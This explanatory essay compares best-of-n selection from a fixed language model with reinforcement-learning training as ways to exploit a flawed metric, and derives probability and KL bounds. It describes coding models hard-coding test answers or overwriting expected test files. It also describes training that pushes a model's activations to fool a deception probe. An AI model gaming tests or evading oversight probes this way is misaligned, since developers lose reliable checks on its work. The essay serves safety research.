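# Selecting from a Fixed Generator: How Far It Limits the Exploitation of a Metric

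## What does it mean to select from a fixed generator?

Selecting from a fixed generator means drawing many outputs from a process that stays the same throughout, scoring each output, and keeping one or more that score well. The process is usually a language model whose weights and prompt stay fixed during selection. A company does this when its system writes a hundred answers to a question and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. A research group does it when it tries fifty ways of making a model safer and adopts the one with the best benchmark result. The main alternative is to train the model on the score, which changes the model. With either method, the score only approximates what people want. Some researchers suspect that selecting on such a score does less damage than training on it, because selection can only return outputs that the unchanged generator produced.

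### A test suite and a lookup table

Suppose a developer wants a function that takes a date and returns the day of the week. She gives a language model this request, along with twenty dates and their correct weekdays as tests, and runs each program the model writes on those tests. Most of the programs that pass all twenty work out weekdays correctly. A few pass only because they contain a table of the twenty test dates and their answers, and they return "Monday" for every other date. Programmers call this special-casing the tests.

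The language model, with its fixed weights and fixed prompt, is the *generator*, and each program is a *candidate*. The *metric* is the number of tests a program passes, which the developer can measure. The *target* is what she wants, a function that gives the right weekday for every date. Much of the literature calls these the "proxy objective" and the "true objective". The lookup table is an *exploit*, a candidate that scores high because of a flaw in the metric but does poorly on the target. A program that crashes isn't an exploit, because it also scores badly on the metric.

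The *base rate*, or *p*, is the probability that a single draw from the generator is an exploit of a given kind. In an invented example, the model writes a correct program three times in ten, a lookup table once in ten thousand, and otherwise something that fails the tests. The generator here is the model together with its prompt, so the base rate depends on both. If the developer adds "do whatever it takes to make the tests pass" to the prompt, she may well get lookup tables more often, but she is then using a different generator.

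Other exploits have their own base rates. For example, a program might open the test file and rewrite the expected answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list test rewriting among the exploits of coding agents in their survey of such behaviour, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They also explain that unit tests, though they look objective, are open to this because a test suite gives the same score to very different behaviours. The honest program and the lookup table, for instance, both get twenty out of twenty.

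A generator's *support* is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. A language model builds text out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives practically every token some probability at every step, so its support contains nearly any program that anyone could type. For most purposes, a more useful notion is *practical reach*, the set of outputs likely to appear at least once in the number of draws one can make. If the developer can make a hundred draws, the chance that they include a lookup table is about 1%, so a lookup table is within the generator's support but outside her practical reach.

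The general worry behind the example is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for purposes of control. The popular form, which Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives beside the original, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Confusingly, "target" in that saying means whatever people push on, which in the terms above is the metric.)

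### Two ways of using the score

The simplest form of selection is *best-of-n*, which draws *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The other form relevant here is *threshold selection*, which draws candidates until one reaches a fixed score. Our developer would be doing this if she kept asking for programs until one passed all twenty tests. Lambert stresses that best-of-n doesn't change the generator's weights, and the same is true of threshold selection, so a program drawn after a million others is as likely to be a lookup table as the first one was.

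Selecting from a fixed generator is a serious alternative to training. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* discusses WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. It reports that best-of-64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because drawing 64 answers let the model visit many more websites. However, selection requires extra computation every time somebody asks a question.

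OpenAI uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, while Lambert uses it for a longer procedure that draws candidates, keeps the top-scoring ones and then fine-tunes the model on them. The longer procedure counts as training because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

*Training on the metric* works through gradient steps. A model's weights are the many numbers that determine the probability of every output. For any particular output, one can calculate which small change to each weight would make that output more likely. In Lambert's account, a gradient step multiplies the direction of this change by a number for how good the output was, so a positive number makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The updated model then writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats for thousands or even millions of batches. If a lookup table appears in one batch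 and scores above average, the next batch will tend to contain slightly more lookup tables, which are then rewarded too.

Selection and training both change the distribution of outputs people get. *KL divergence* measures the size of that change. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over outputs from the new distribution, and its unit is the nat. Zero nats means that nothing has changed, and one nat means, roughly, that a typical output from the new distribution is 2.7 times as likely as before.

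For threshold selection, the KL divergence is easy to calculate. As OpenAI points out, it is the negative logarithm of the chance that one draw passes. Three programs in ten pass our developer's tests, so the divergence is about 1.2 nats. Every passing program, honest or not, becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and the lookup table's probability rises from one in ten thousand to one in three thousand. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a good result, though. OpenAI writes that "not all nats are equal," meaning that the same divergence can have different effects depending on the method.

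### The argument

With these terms, the case for selection takes four steps.

1. Selection returns only candidates that the generator proposed.
2. So if the generator never proposes a certain exploit, selection never returns it, however high it would have scored.
3. Training on the metric changes the generator, and it can make an output common that the generator used to propose only rarely.
4. So, with the same metric and the same starting generator, selection exposes the metric to fewer of its flaws than training does.

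The first two steps are true by definition, and the third describes what gradient steps are for. A sceptic can reasonably doubt the fourth. It holds only while the number of draws is modest, because even a rare exploit is likely to appear among enough candidates. It also helps little when the generator is already bad. If the model wrote lookup tables one time in three, the developer would see plenty of them without training anything. And "fewer flaws" means fewer kinds of exploit, but a single common one is enough to spoil the result.

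### The dispute over RLHF

People debated much of this in December 2022, in the replies to Buck Shlegeris's AI Alignment Forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (Buck, 2022). The post was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a metric based on people's ratings, usually through a second model that predicts those ratings. Shlegeris wrote that RLHF did not seem worse to him than other ways of getting useful work out of a model, such as having it write 100 outputs and letting a different model pick the best. He added that many people disagreed and that he had yet to hear a compelling argument from them.

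One explanation, from a commenter called davidad, starts with the systematic mistakes that human raters make, such as preferring an impressive confabulation to "I don't know". A model that has learned to predict internet text has also learned some of that text's correlation between looking well reasoned and being coherent. Reinforcement learning trains the model to look well reasoned, which breaks the correlation. Filtering finished outputs raises the score without changing the correlation, so outputs that pass the filter are more likely to have the quality that the raters thought they were choosing.

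This does not depend on support. Erik Jenner, another commenter, gave the clearest illustration. If two quantities, the metric and the target, tend to rise together and we draw a thousand pairs, the pair with the highest metric will very probably have a high target as well. With a correlation of one half, that pair is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the metric and 1.6 above on the target. If we instead shift the whole distribution until an ordinary draw has a metric that high, and the shift moves only the metric, the target does not rise.

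Buck was unconvinced. During training, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the score to discourage the model from moving away from the original. He replied that, with this penalty, ideal reinforcement learning produces the original distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and he saw no general reason for this to be worse than best-of-n. He also said he would prefer an argument that didn't depend on the penalty. His concern seems justified, since Lambert reports that penalties have become less common as training has moved towards reasoning tasks, and that many developers turn them off entirely.

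Training with a KL penalty is much harder to set up safely than selecting from a fixed generator, as a commenter called LawrenceC illustrated. Suppose there are a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. If we accept any sentence that scores above 99, the chance of getting the adversarial one is about one in ten thousand. With a KL penalty, by Buck's formula, a penalty heavy enough to hold the adversarial sentence to half of all outputs would leave the best ordinary sentence only about 1.4 percent likelier than the worst, so the training would achieve almost nothing.

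LawrenceC also guessed that Jenner's case for filtering was that training can reach outputs outside the original model's support (those with zero probability), while sampling cannot. LawrenceC then pointed out that this is false. Language models give every token a probability above zero, barring rounding errors or a developer restricting sampling to the likelier tokens, so enough draws would find whatever training finds. LawrenceC called this objection pedantic, with good reason. Reinforcement learning regularly produces sentences 30 nats from the original model, and matching this by selection would take about ten trillion draws, which nobody is going to make. But LawrenceC doubted that the best of ten trillion would be safe either. Jenner replied that he had never claimed anything about zero probability. His point was that training and selection might find different solutions at the same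 strength.

The thread contains two separate questions. The first is which exploits selection can reach at all. The four numbered steps address this one, and selection comes out safer, by a margin that depends on base rates and on how many candidates people draw. The second is how often an exploit wins once it is within reach, which the commenters did not settle. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer only because people hardly ever filter hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does. Rohin Shah expected selection to do worse than training at the extremes, because training can raise scores by changing how the model produces its outputs, whereas selection has to find stranger and stranger samples. Buck thought one would need to know how the metric and the target vary together before saying which method fails more at a given score. He also cited an experiment by Gao,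 Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, as finding a similar relationship between metric and target for both methods, though he doubted that it showed much about the long run.

The developer's lookup table shows that the two questions can have very different answers. If a table appears in a batch of a hundred with thirty correct programs, all thirty-one pass every test, and if she breaks the tie at random, she picks the table one time in thirty-one. Now suppose she adds running speed to the metric, and looking up an answer is faster than working it out. The generator still writes lookup tables once in ten thousand tries, but best-of-n now selects the table whenever one appears.

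## How much more likely can selection make a rare output?

Best-of-*n* can make an output at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single draw. With a hundred draws, the developer with the weekday function therefore has at most about a 1% chance of ending up with a lookup table, however well the table scores. The proof is short and assumes nothing about the metric. Applying the bound is harder, because it requires a value for the base rate *p*, which is almost never exactly zero for a language model.

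### Very few outputs are impossible

A language model's support is so wide because the model uses softmax to turn its raw number for each token into a probability. Softmax exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of the exponentials, and the exponential of a finite number is always positive. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, every finite text that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability, though often one so small that a finite sample is very unlikely to include the text.

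Exact zeros have other causes. Developers often restrict sampling to the *k* most likely tokens at each step (top-k), or to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some cutoff, such as 95% (top-p, where "p" is not the base rate). All other tokens then have a probability of exactly zero. A computer can also round a tiny probability down to zero. Some generators can only produce options from a fixed list. If a team picks the best of fifty listed training configurations, any configuration not on the list has a probability of zero.

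Truncation works token by token, so it removes only texts that contain at least one very surprising token, such as a string of gibberish that happens to score well on a learned metric. A lookup table survives truncation because it consists of brackets, dates and weekday names, and its entries are easy to predict after the first. It may even become slightly more common, because truncation shifts the probability of the removed tokens to those that remain.

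Outputs missing from a stored pool of samples also have exactly zero chance of being selected. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses training on answers that the original model wrote in advance and a program checked. It proves that even an ideal optimizer with the right weights can't recover outputs missing from the pool, and that going over the stored answers more times doesn't help. Drawing more answers from the original model helps only by raising the chance that the missing output appears. This limit helps the developer when the missing output is an exploit. If she saves a hundred programs and none is a lookup table, she will never select one, whatever metric she uses and however often she ranks them. She loses that guarantee when she draws a fresh batch.

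For an ordinary language model, then, "the generator never proposes it" has to mean that the output is outside practical reach.

### Single sentences and kinds of output

LawrenceC's figure of 30 nats, from the thread under Buck's post, is a cross-entropy, which here measures how improbable a sentence is under the base model. A sentence at 30 nats has a probability of e^−30, or about one in 10^13.

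As a guide to how many draws it takes to reproduce one particular sentence, the figure is right. As a measure of how far training outreaches selection, it's too generous to training, because any specific long sentence is improbable. Suppose a base model finds each token two nats surprising on average. A fifteen-token sentence that it wrote itself, on the first try, then also stands at 30 nats, and somebody who wanted to see the same sentence again word for word might wait another ten trillion draws. KL divergence corrects for this by subtracting the trained model's own randomness. If the trained model's sentences average 30 nats under the base model and 20 nats under the trained model itself, the KL divergence is only 10 nats, which selection can match with tens of thousands of draws. (How much KL training really uses is a question for the experiments.)

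The same mistake is easy to make with exploits, so *p* has to be the probability of a kind of behaviour, added up over all the ways of writing it. The model writes a lookup table once in ten thousand draws. If it shuffled the developer's twenty test dates at random each time, any particular table would have a probability of about 4 × 10^−23, because the dates can stand in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders. She would be wrong to conclude that she will never see a lookup table, because the order of the entries and the variable names don't matter to her, and the probability of getting some lookup table is still one in ten thousand per draw.

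To measure whether a model can solve a problem, Wu and colleagues add up the probability of all correct completions. This gives a success probability *s* for each question, and the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. When *s* is far below 1/n, a success is rare. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, their base model answered 12% of questions correctly with one attempt each and all of them with 2,048 attempts each. The same formula applies when a success is an exploit of the metric.

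How broadly to define the kind depends on what one wants to know. If the developer asks whether her chosen program is an exploit of any sort, she needs the combined rate of lookup tables, rewritten tests and every other exploit that passes. A thousand different exploits, each with a base rate of one in a million, can have a combined base rate of one in a thousand. I think the easiest way to misuse the bound is to imagine one exotic exploit, correctly judge it very rare, and forget how many others there are.

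### The *n*-fold limit

Best-of-*n* can only return an exploit if at least one of the *n* candidates is an exploit. A single draw avoids this with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

P(the returned candidate is an exploit) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The first inequality becomes an equality when the exploit outscores everything else, as the lookup table does once the developer rewards running speed. If honest programs tie with it or beat it, the true probability is lower. The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

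Neither step depends on what the metric measures, so the limit holds even if an adversary designed the metric. The simpler bound, *np*, also doesn't require independent draws. It still holds if a server sometimes reuses a random seed and returns the same program twice, as long as each draw taken alone has probability *p* of being an exploit.

The table gives the numbers for an exploit with a base rate of one in a million.

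| Candidates drawn (*n*) | Chance that at least one is an exploit | np |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | above 100%, so no limit |

The chance of finding at least one exploit among *n* candidates stays below 1% only while *n* is below about 0.01/*p*, and it reaches 99% when *n* is about 4.6/*p*. Increasing the number of candidates by a factor of about 460 therefore takes an exploit from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present, which is not a large increase when computing gets cheaper every year.

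For individual outputs there is an exact formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive it in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than a given output, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-*n* returns the output when all *n* draws score no higher than it and at least one of them is the output itself, which has probability F^n − G^n. The output's original probability is F − G. Elementary algebra gives:

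F^n − G^n = (F − G) × (F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)G + … + G^(n−1))

The second bracket has *n* terms, none of them greater than one, so no output's probability can rise more than *n*-fold.

Selection raises the probability of most outputs by much less than the full factor. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that when no single output is very likely, the factor is n × Q^(n−1), where n is the number of candidates and Q is the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. With a hundred candidates, an output at the top becomes a hundred times as likely, one at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile about 300 times less likely. A lookup table with a wrong entry passes only nineteen of the developer's twenty tests, while three programs in ten pass all twenty, so the table has practically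 no chance of being selected from a batch of a hundred. This is only slightly reassuring, because the exploits people worry about score at the top.

Threshold selection has a limit of the same form, with the expected number of draws in place of *n*. If a share *w* of draws pass the threshold, each passing output becomes 1/*w* times as likely, and Beirami and colleagues note that the expected number of draws is also 1/*w*. If a developer accepts only scores that one program in a million reaches, every program that passes becomes a million times as likely, including any exploits.

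The argument also covers harms that come in degrees, such as money lost or hours of downtime. If no output becomes more than *n* times as likely, the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm rises at most *n*-fold. LawrenceC raised a related theorem under Buck's post, from Taylor's 2015 paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring 1/*t* of outputs. Its expected harm is at most *t* times that of an ordinary draw for every such measure, and no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

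The limit on how much selection can raise an output's probability applies to a one-in-a-million insight as much as to a one-in-a-million exploit. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* observes that a rare correct answer can't be both nearly certain under the ideal trained model and possible to find with few samples from the original one.

### The limit in nats

Researchers usually describe the strength of selection by its KL divergence from the generator. The *n*-fold limit gives a quick bound. If no output becomes more than *n* times as likely, the average logarithm of the ratio can't exceed log n. Beirami and colleagues prove something slightly tighter:

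KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the generator ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, we can place all possible outputs side by side on a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing score, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. Drawing an output is then the same as picking a random point on the line and checking which stretch it falls in. Best-of-*n* picks *n* random points and keeps the one furthest to the right. The position *v* of that point has density n × v^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this density over the positions of the winning point gives the KL divergence for points, which is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence for outputs cannot be larger, because recording only the stretch a point fell in discards its position within the stretch, and discarding information never increases KL divergence.

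The proof assumes independent draws, a finite number of possible outputs and no ties in the score. Test-suite scores do tie, since many programs pass all twenty tests. However, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mroueh (2024) derived similar bounds without assuming that there are no ties.

The bound is about 5.9 nats for a thousand candidates and about 12.8 for a million. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds roughly 2.3 nats.

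Many earlier papers treated the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a generator that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and a metric that prefers 1. Drawing more candidates can't raise the divergence above log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is its value when the output is always 1, but the formula keeps growing. The formula is usually close for long texts. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so with a thousand candidates and no output more likely than one in ten billion, the error is at most 0.0002 nats.

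### Why a small divergence can hide a large risk

The KL divergence from a trusted generator is a poor measure of risk, because two systems with similar divergences can produce a rare exploit at very different rates. Suppose the exploit has a base rate of one in a million, and someone changes the generator so that 5% of its outputs are this exploit and the rest keep their old proportions. The exploit is now 50,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.49 nats. Best-of-3 has a similar divergence, at most 0.43 nats, but it can raise the exploit's rate to at most three in a million.

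Two distributions can be only half a nat apart and still give some outputs probabilities that differ by a large factor, because KL divergence is an average. It is the mean logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studies how well a pre-trained model covers the data it learned from, measures the tail instead with a "coverage profile", the share of cases in which the ratio is at least *N*. The paper shows that this share is at most the KL divergence divided by (log *N* − 1). For the example above, with *N* at 50,000, the ceiling is 5.01%, so the altered generator is about as bad as half a nat permits.

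Under a KL bound alone, making an exploit rarer in the generator barely lowers how common it can become. Half a nat of KL divergence is enough to raise an exploit from one in a billion outputs to about 3%. Best-of-*n* can make any output at most *n* times more likely, so an exploit that starts a thousand times rarer has a maximum probability a thousand times lower. This *n*-fold limit is a much stronger guarantee than the KL bound derived from it because it applies to each output separately.

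Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that KL divergence, which is a mean, improved steadily while the coverage profile, which describes the tail, sometimes got worse. When they drew many samples per problem, the coverage profile was a better predictor than KL divergence of whether any sample would be correct. Gui and colleagues similarly found that measured KL failed to reflect large differences in response length. They warn that policies with the same KL divergence may behave in radically different ways.

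A smaller divergence doesn't even guarantee a smaller error in the metric. Wahi (2026) gives a counterexample in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a single-author preprint whose arithmetic is easy to check by hand. There are three possible outputs, each with probability one third, and all three are worth nothing. The metric wrongly gives the second output a score of 1 and correctly gives the others 0. Wahi compares two classes of policies (a policy here is just a way of distributing probability over the outputs), both of which include the original generator:

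| Class | Its other policy | Largest KL divergence | Largest average overestimate by the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.333, 0.40, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Class A reaches about twenty times as far from the generator as Class B, but it moves probability away from the overrated output, so its largest error is the one the generator already had. Class B stays close to the generator but moves probability toward the overrated output. Wahi notes that nothing gets worse in this example, since every output has the same true value. The example shows only that the metric doesn't necessarily overestimate a policy more when the policy is farther from the generator.

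In another of Wahi's examples, selection does real damage. A generator has five possible outputs, and the most common, with probability one half, is worthless. A flawed metric gives this output the highest score, so best-of-4 returns it whenever it appears among the four draws, which happens about 94% of the time. The average true value falls from 0.31 to 0.05, and the KL divergence is about half a nat. The *n*-fold limit doesn't constrain the result here, because with a base rate of one half, np already reaches 100% at two candidates.

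KL divergence does limit how much the average of a bounded quantity can change between two distributions. This limit is Pinsker's inequality, which Wahi uses, as do Aminian and colleagues. If the metric's error always lies in a range of width M, the average error changes by at most M × √(KL/2). But that average can never change by more than M anyway, so the inequality is informative only below 2 nats. The KL bound for best-of-*n* passes 2 nats at twenty candidates. With a thousand candidates, Pinsker's inequality gives no protection, while the *n*-fold limit still keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit to at most one in a thousand.

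### Repeating the selection many times

So far the developer has chosen one program, but a company that runs best-of-*n* for every customer request makes a separate selection each time. If it handles *m* tasks and the exploit has base rate *p* on each, the expected number of tasks that end in an exploit is at most *mnp*. If the base rate differs between tasks, the limit is *n* times the sum of the base rates. Both limits hold even if the tasks are not independent.

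With a million tasks, a hundred candidates per task and a base rate of one in a million, the company should expect at most a hundred exploited tasks, compared with one if it did no selection. Whether a hundred is acceptable depends on what an exploit does. The company could probably tolerate a hundred incorrect weekday functions in a million, but not a hundred programs that delete a customer's files.

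A million draws can go into one selection, which picks the best of a million candidates, or into ten thousand selections, which each pick the best of a hundred for a different task. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the exploit, and the exploit always wins when it appears, both approaches have a 63% chance of at least one exploited result. The large selection produces only one result, so if that result is an exploited training method that a laboratory applies to all its models, they all inherit the flaw. With the small selections, the expected damage is about one task in ten thousand.

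Base rates also vary widely between tasks, and an average can hide this. Wu and colleagues tested a base model on a set of leg-counting puzzles, and it solved 4% of them with one attempt each. With 1,024 attempts each, it solved 40%. It would have solved practically all of them if every puzzle had a 4% success rate, so many puzzles must have had success rates far below the average.

Exploits may well cluster in the same way. Suppose that a certain exploit has a base rate of 1% on one task in ten thousand and is impossible on the rest. The average base rate is still one in a million, as before. Among a million tasks, a hundred are vulnerable, and best-of-100 returns an exploit on up to 63 of them. Drawing more candidates can't raise that number above a hundred, so the company as a whole is better off than with an even spread. A customer with one of the vulnerable tasks is much worse off, because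 best-of-100 can now return an exploit more often than not.

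## How can training reach exploits that sampling would miss?

Training can turn an exploit that a model produces once in ten thousand draws into one that it produces half the time. In the usual kind of training, the exploit must first appear in a sample, as in selection. After that, training can reach further than selection because each success makes the next one more likely. Training can also find an exploit without first sampling it when the metric is differentiable and developers pass gradients through it.

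### The first success

The basic training method is REINFORCE, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, describe as the basis of the popular algorithms PPO and GRPO. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to an output y, and r(y) the score of that output. Training tries to raise the average score J, which is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all outputs. A change in the weights affects only π(y), and the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y). Therefore:

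∇J = the average of r(y) × ∇log π(y) over outputs y drawn from the model

Each training step adds α × ∇J to the weights, where α is a small number called the learning rate. Computing ∇J exactly would require averaging over every possible text, which nobody can do, so developers estimate it by averaging over a batch of sampled outputs.

With a pass/fail score, r(y) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so failed outputs contribute nothing to the estimated gradient. If a batch contains no success, the estimate is zero and the weights don't change. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses an update of the same form, in which the score multiplies the whole step. Many developers first subtract the batch's average score, but this doesn't help when every score is zero, because the average is zero too. Subtracting a fixed positive number instead would lower the probability of the sampled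 outputs and spread it over all the others, without favouring the exploit.

If only the exploit scores, training needs as many draws to find it as selection does, 1/*p* on average. Chen and colleagues write that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for methods like GRPO, and cite earlier work in which a model's best-of-*n* results strongly indicated how well it would do after reinforcement learning.

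For the developer with the weekday function, the gradient is almost never zero, because three programs in ten pass honestly. Training starts to favour those programs long before it samples a lookup table. In the meantime, it may also make lookup tables more likely, depending on what they have in common with the honest programs.

### What one success changes

Suppose first that the model stores a separate raw number, or logit, for each output and turns these into probabilities with softmax. When a rare output is sampled and scores 1, a REINFORCE step with learning rate α raises its logit by nearly α and barely changes the logits of other rare outputs. The odds of the sampled output grow by a factor of about e^α.

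Suppose an exploit has a base rate of one in ten thousand, no other output scores, and the training step is large enough that each success multiplies the exploit's odds by about 2.7. The first success takes 10,000 draws on average, the second about 3,700 more and the third about 1,350. After nine successes and roughly 16,000 draws, most of them spent waiting for the first success, 45% of the model's outputs are exploits. Real training takes smaller steps, so it needs more successes. If each success raised the odds by only 1%, the same change would take about a million draws.

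Best-of-16,000 sampling would probably have found the exploit too, so training has no great advantage for a single decision. But each further draw from the trained model is an exploit almost half the time, while the rate for the fixed generator is still one in ten thousand.

Language models don't have a separate logit for each output. They compute all their logits from shared weights, so a step that makes one output more likely changes many others. Huang and colleagues study a simple version of this in which every output has a list of features, such as "contains a list of the test inputs", and its logit is a weighted sum of them. The weights are the same for every prompt. A success on output y then changes the logit of any other output y′ by:

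α × φ(y′) · (φ(y) − average φ)

Here φ is the list of features, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. An output that was never sampled becomes more likely if it shares the features that distinguish the successful output from a typical one.

Suppose the base rate of lookup tables is one in ten thousand on the weekday task and one in a million on a tax calculation. If training on weekdays raises the weight of the table feature by 5, the odds of a lookup table grow about 148-fold on both tasks. The rate on the tax task rises to about one in 6,800, even though the model may never have written a tax program during training. Selecting a lookup table for the weekday task would not have changed the rate on the tax task.

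Through the same mechanism, learning from honest successes can also lead a model to exploits. A model that learns to open the test file to find out what a function should return has also learned the first step in rewriting that file.

### An exploit in three steps

Some exploits are too rare to appear whole, but their parts appear fairly often. Suppose a developer sets a task so hard that the model never solves it honestly. Her tests are in three files, and a program can pass all the tests in a file by overwriting the expected answers there. For each file, one in a thousand of the model's programs does this, independently of the other two files, so one in a billion does it to all three.

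Best-of-*n* needs about 700 million draws for an even chance of seeing the full exploit. (The number is log 2 divided by 10^−9.)

If the metric gives a third of the marks for each file tampered with, training needs only thousands of draws. About one program in 333 tampers with some file and earns a partial score. With steps as large as in the earlier example, the chance of tampering with a given file rises from one in a thousand to about one in two within 1,600 draws. The chances for all three files rise over the same draws, so by then about one program in seven passes everything. If the second file counted only after the program had tampered with the first, and the third only after the second, training would take longer, but still only several thousand draws.

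Selection can't accumulate progress in this way. With the same partial marks, best-of-1,000 returns a program that has tampered with at least one file 95% of the time, but the next batch starts again from one in a thousand. For an even chance of seeing two files overwritten in one program, the developer would have to draw about 230,000. (She could put the partly successful program into the next prompt, but then the generator is no longer fixed.)

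Training loses its advantage over best-of-*n* if the developer gives credit only for passing all three files. With batches of a thousand programs, the gradient would be zero for a million batches on average, and an even chance of finding a program that passes would take 700 million draws, the same as for best-of-*n*. This is a good reason to prefer pass/fail scores when partial marks are easy to get by cheating. But developers often add partial marks because honest programs also improve in small steps, and a model that gets no credit for half a solution may never learn to write a whole one.

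Pass/fail scoring on one task also doesn't stop the model from applying habits it learned on other tasks. Suppose the model trains on many other tasks that have only one test file each, so tampering with that file is rewarded immediately. If shared weights then raise the chance of tampering to one in two for every file, the full exploit on the hard task has a probability of one in eight before it has been rewarded there.

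### When gradients pass through the metric

A test suite's score for one program doesn't show how a slightly different program would have scored. But some metrics are neural networks, so developers can use calculus to work out how small changes would affect the score. These metrics include reward models, which predict human ratings, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) and estimate, say, whether the model is being deceptive. If developers train the model by passing gradients through such a metric, the gradients show how to change each activation to improve the score, so training can move the model toward an exploit without sampling it first.

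Imagine a probe that reads a thousand activations, adds some and subtracts the others, and raises an alarm when the total is high. Training can move each activation by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, and the total falls by 10. If someone instead moved each activation by 0.01 up or down at random, the total would typically change by about 0.3. The chance that all thousand random moves point the right way is about one in 10^301, so no realistic number of draws would find the change that the gradient gives in a single step. (A real model can't necessarily adjust all its activations independently, so the actual advantage is probably smaller.)

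Korbak, Perez and Buckley warn in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that get a wrong score because of small, well-chosen changes. They also warn that language models trained against a reward model can exploit these examples.

However, using a reward model doesn't by itself remove the need for sampling. Text consists of separate tokens, and a gradient can't pass through the choice of one token over another. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model therefore scores finished text, and developers use only the score, as they would with a test suite. They can instead feed the reward model a weighted blend of tokens, which lets the gradient through, but an exploit that works on blends may fail once the model has to write actual words.

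A probe on activations has no such gap, and a KL penalty may not help much either, because it only compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to text. A model could in principle rearrange its activations to satisfy the probe while giving text the same probabilities as before, which would keep the KL divergence at zero. Best-of-*n* with the same probe only chooses among the activations of an unchanged model, so the *n*-fold limit still holds.

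### Breaking a correlation

Under Buck's post, davidad argued that training may break a correlation that filtering keeps, even when both methods reach the same score. Jenner explained how this could happen by treating a weight change as an intervention on a causal graph. A model might have partly separate mechanisms for producing true statements and for producing statements that people rate highly, and training could strengthen the second without strengthening the first. He didn't expect the two to be cleanly separable, and he became much less sure of the argument after considering KL penalties.

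His doubts make sense if we return to his two correlated quantities and work out the KL divergence as well. Let both have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this time with a correlation of 0.6. There are at least three ways to raise the metric to 3.2:

| Method | Average metric | Average target | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of 1,000 by metric | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
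| Shift the metric's mean and nothing else | 3.2 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Multiply each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the metric | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

The second row shows the outcome Jenner feared, and the third shows the result of ideal training with a KL penalty. This training does as well on the target as selection and stays slightly closer to the original distribution. Breaking the correlation requires more KL divergence than keeping it, because pairs with a very high metric and an ordinary target were rare in the original distribution. A KL penalty therefore discourages that outcome, at least in this example.

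Sam Marks, another commenter, worked out a case with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas in which training does break the correlation. Their model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. The model gives them weights α, β and γ, which add up to 1 (this α is not the learning rate), and the output has:

truth = α × a + β × b

persuasiveness = α × a + γ × c

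Here a, b and c are random draws from the submodules' own normal distributions. People can measure only persuasiveness, but they want truth.

Suppose the three weights are equal, A and B average 1, C averages 2, and every submodule has a standard deviation of 1. An untrained output then averages 1 on persuasiveness and 0.67 on truth. About one output in sixty reaches a persuasiveness of 2, and outputs with exactly that persuasiveness average 1.17 on truth, so filtering makes the outputs truer. Training that adjusts only the weights puts all the weight on C, because C gives the most persuasiveness per unit of weight. Average persuasiveness is then also 2, but truth falls from 0.67 to 0. If A had been the more persuasive submodule, training would have put all the weight on A, and truth would have risen.

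In Marks's example, filtering can also require millions of samples. If C averaged 4 instead of 2, training would reach a persuasiveness of 4 just as easily, but only about one in 2.7 million untrained outputs would score that high.

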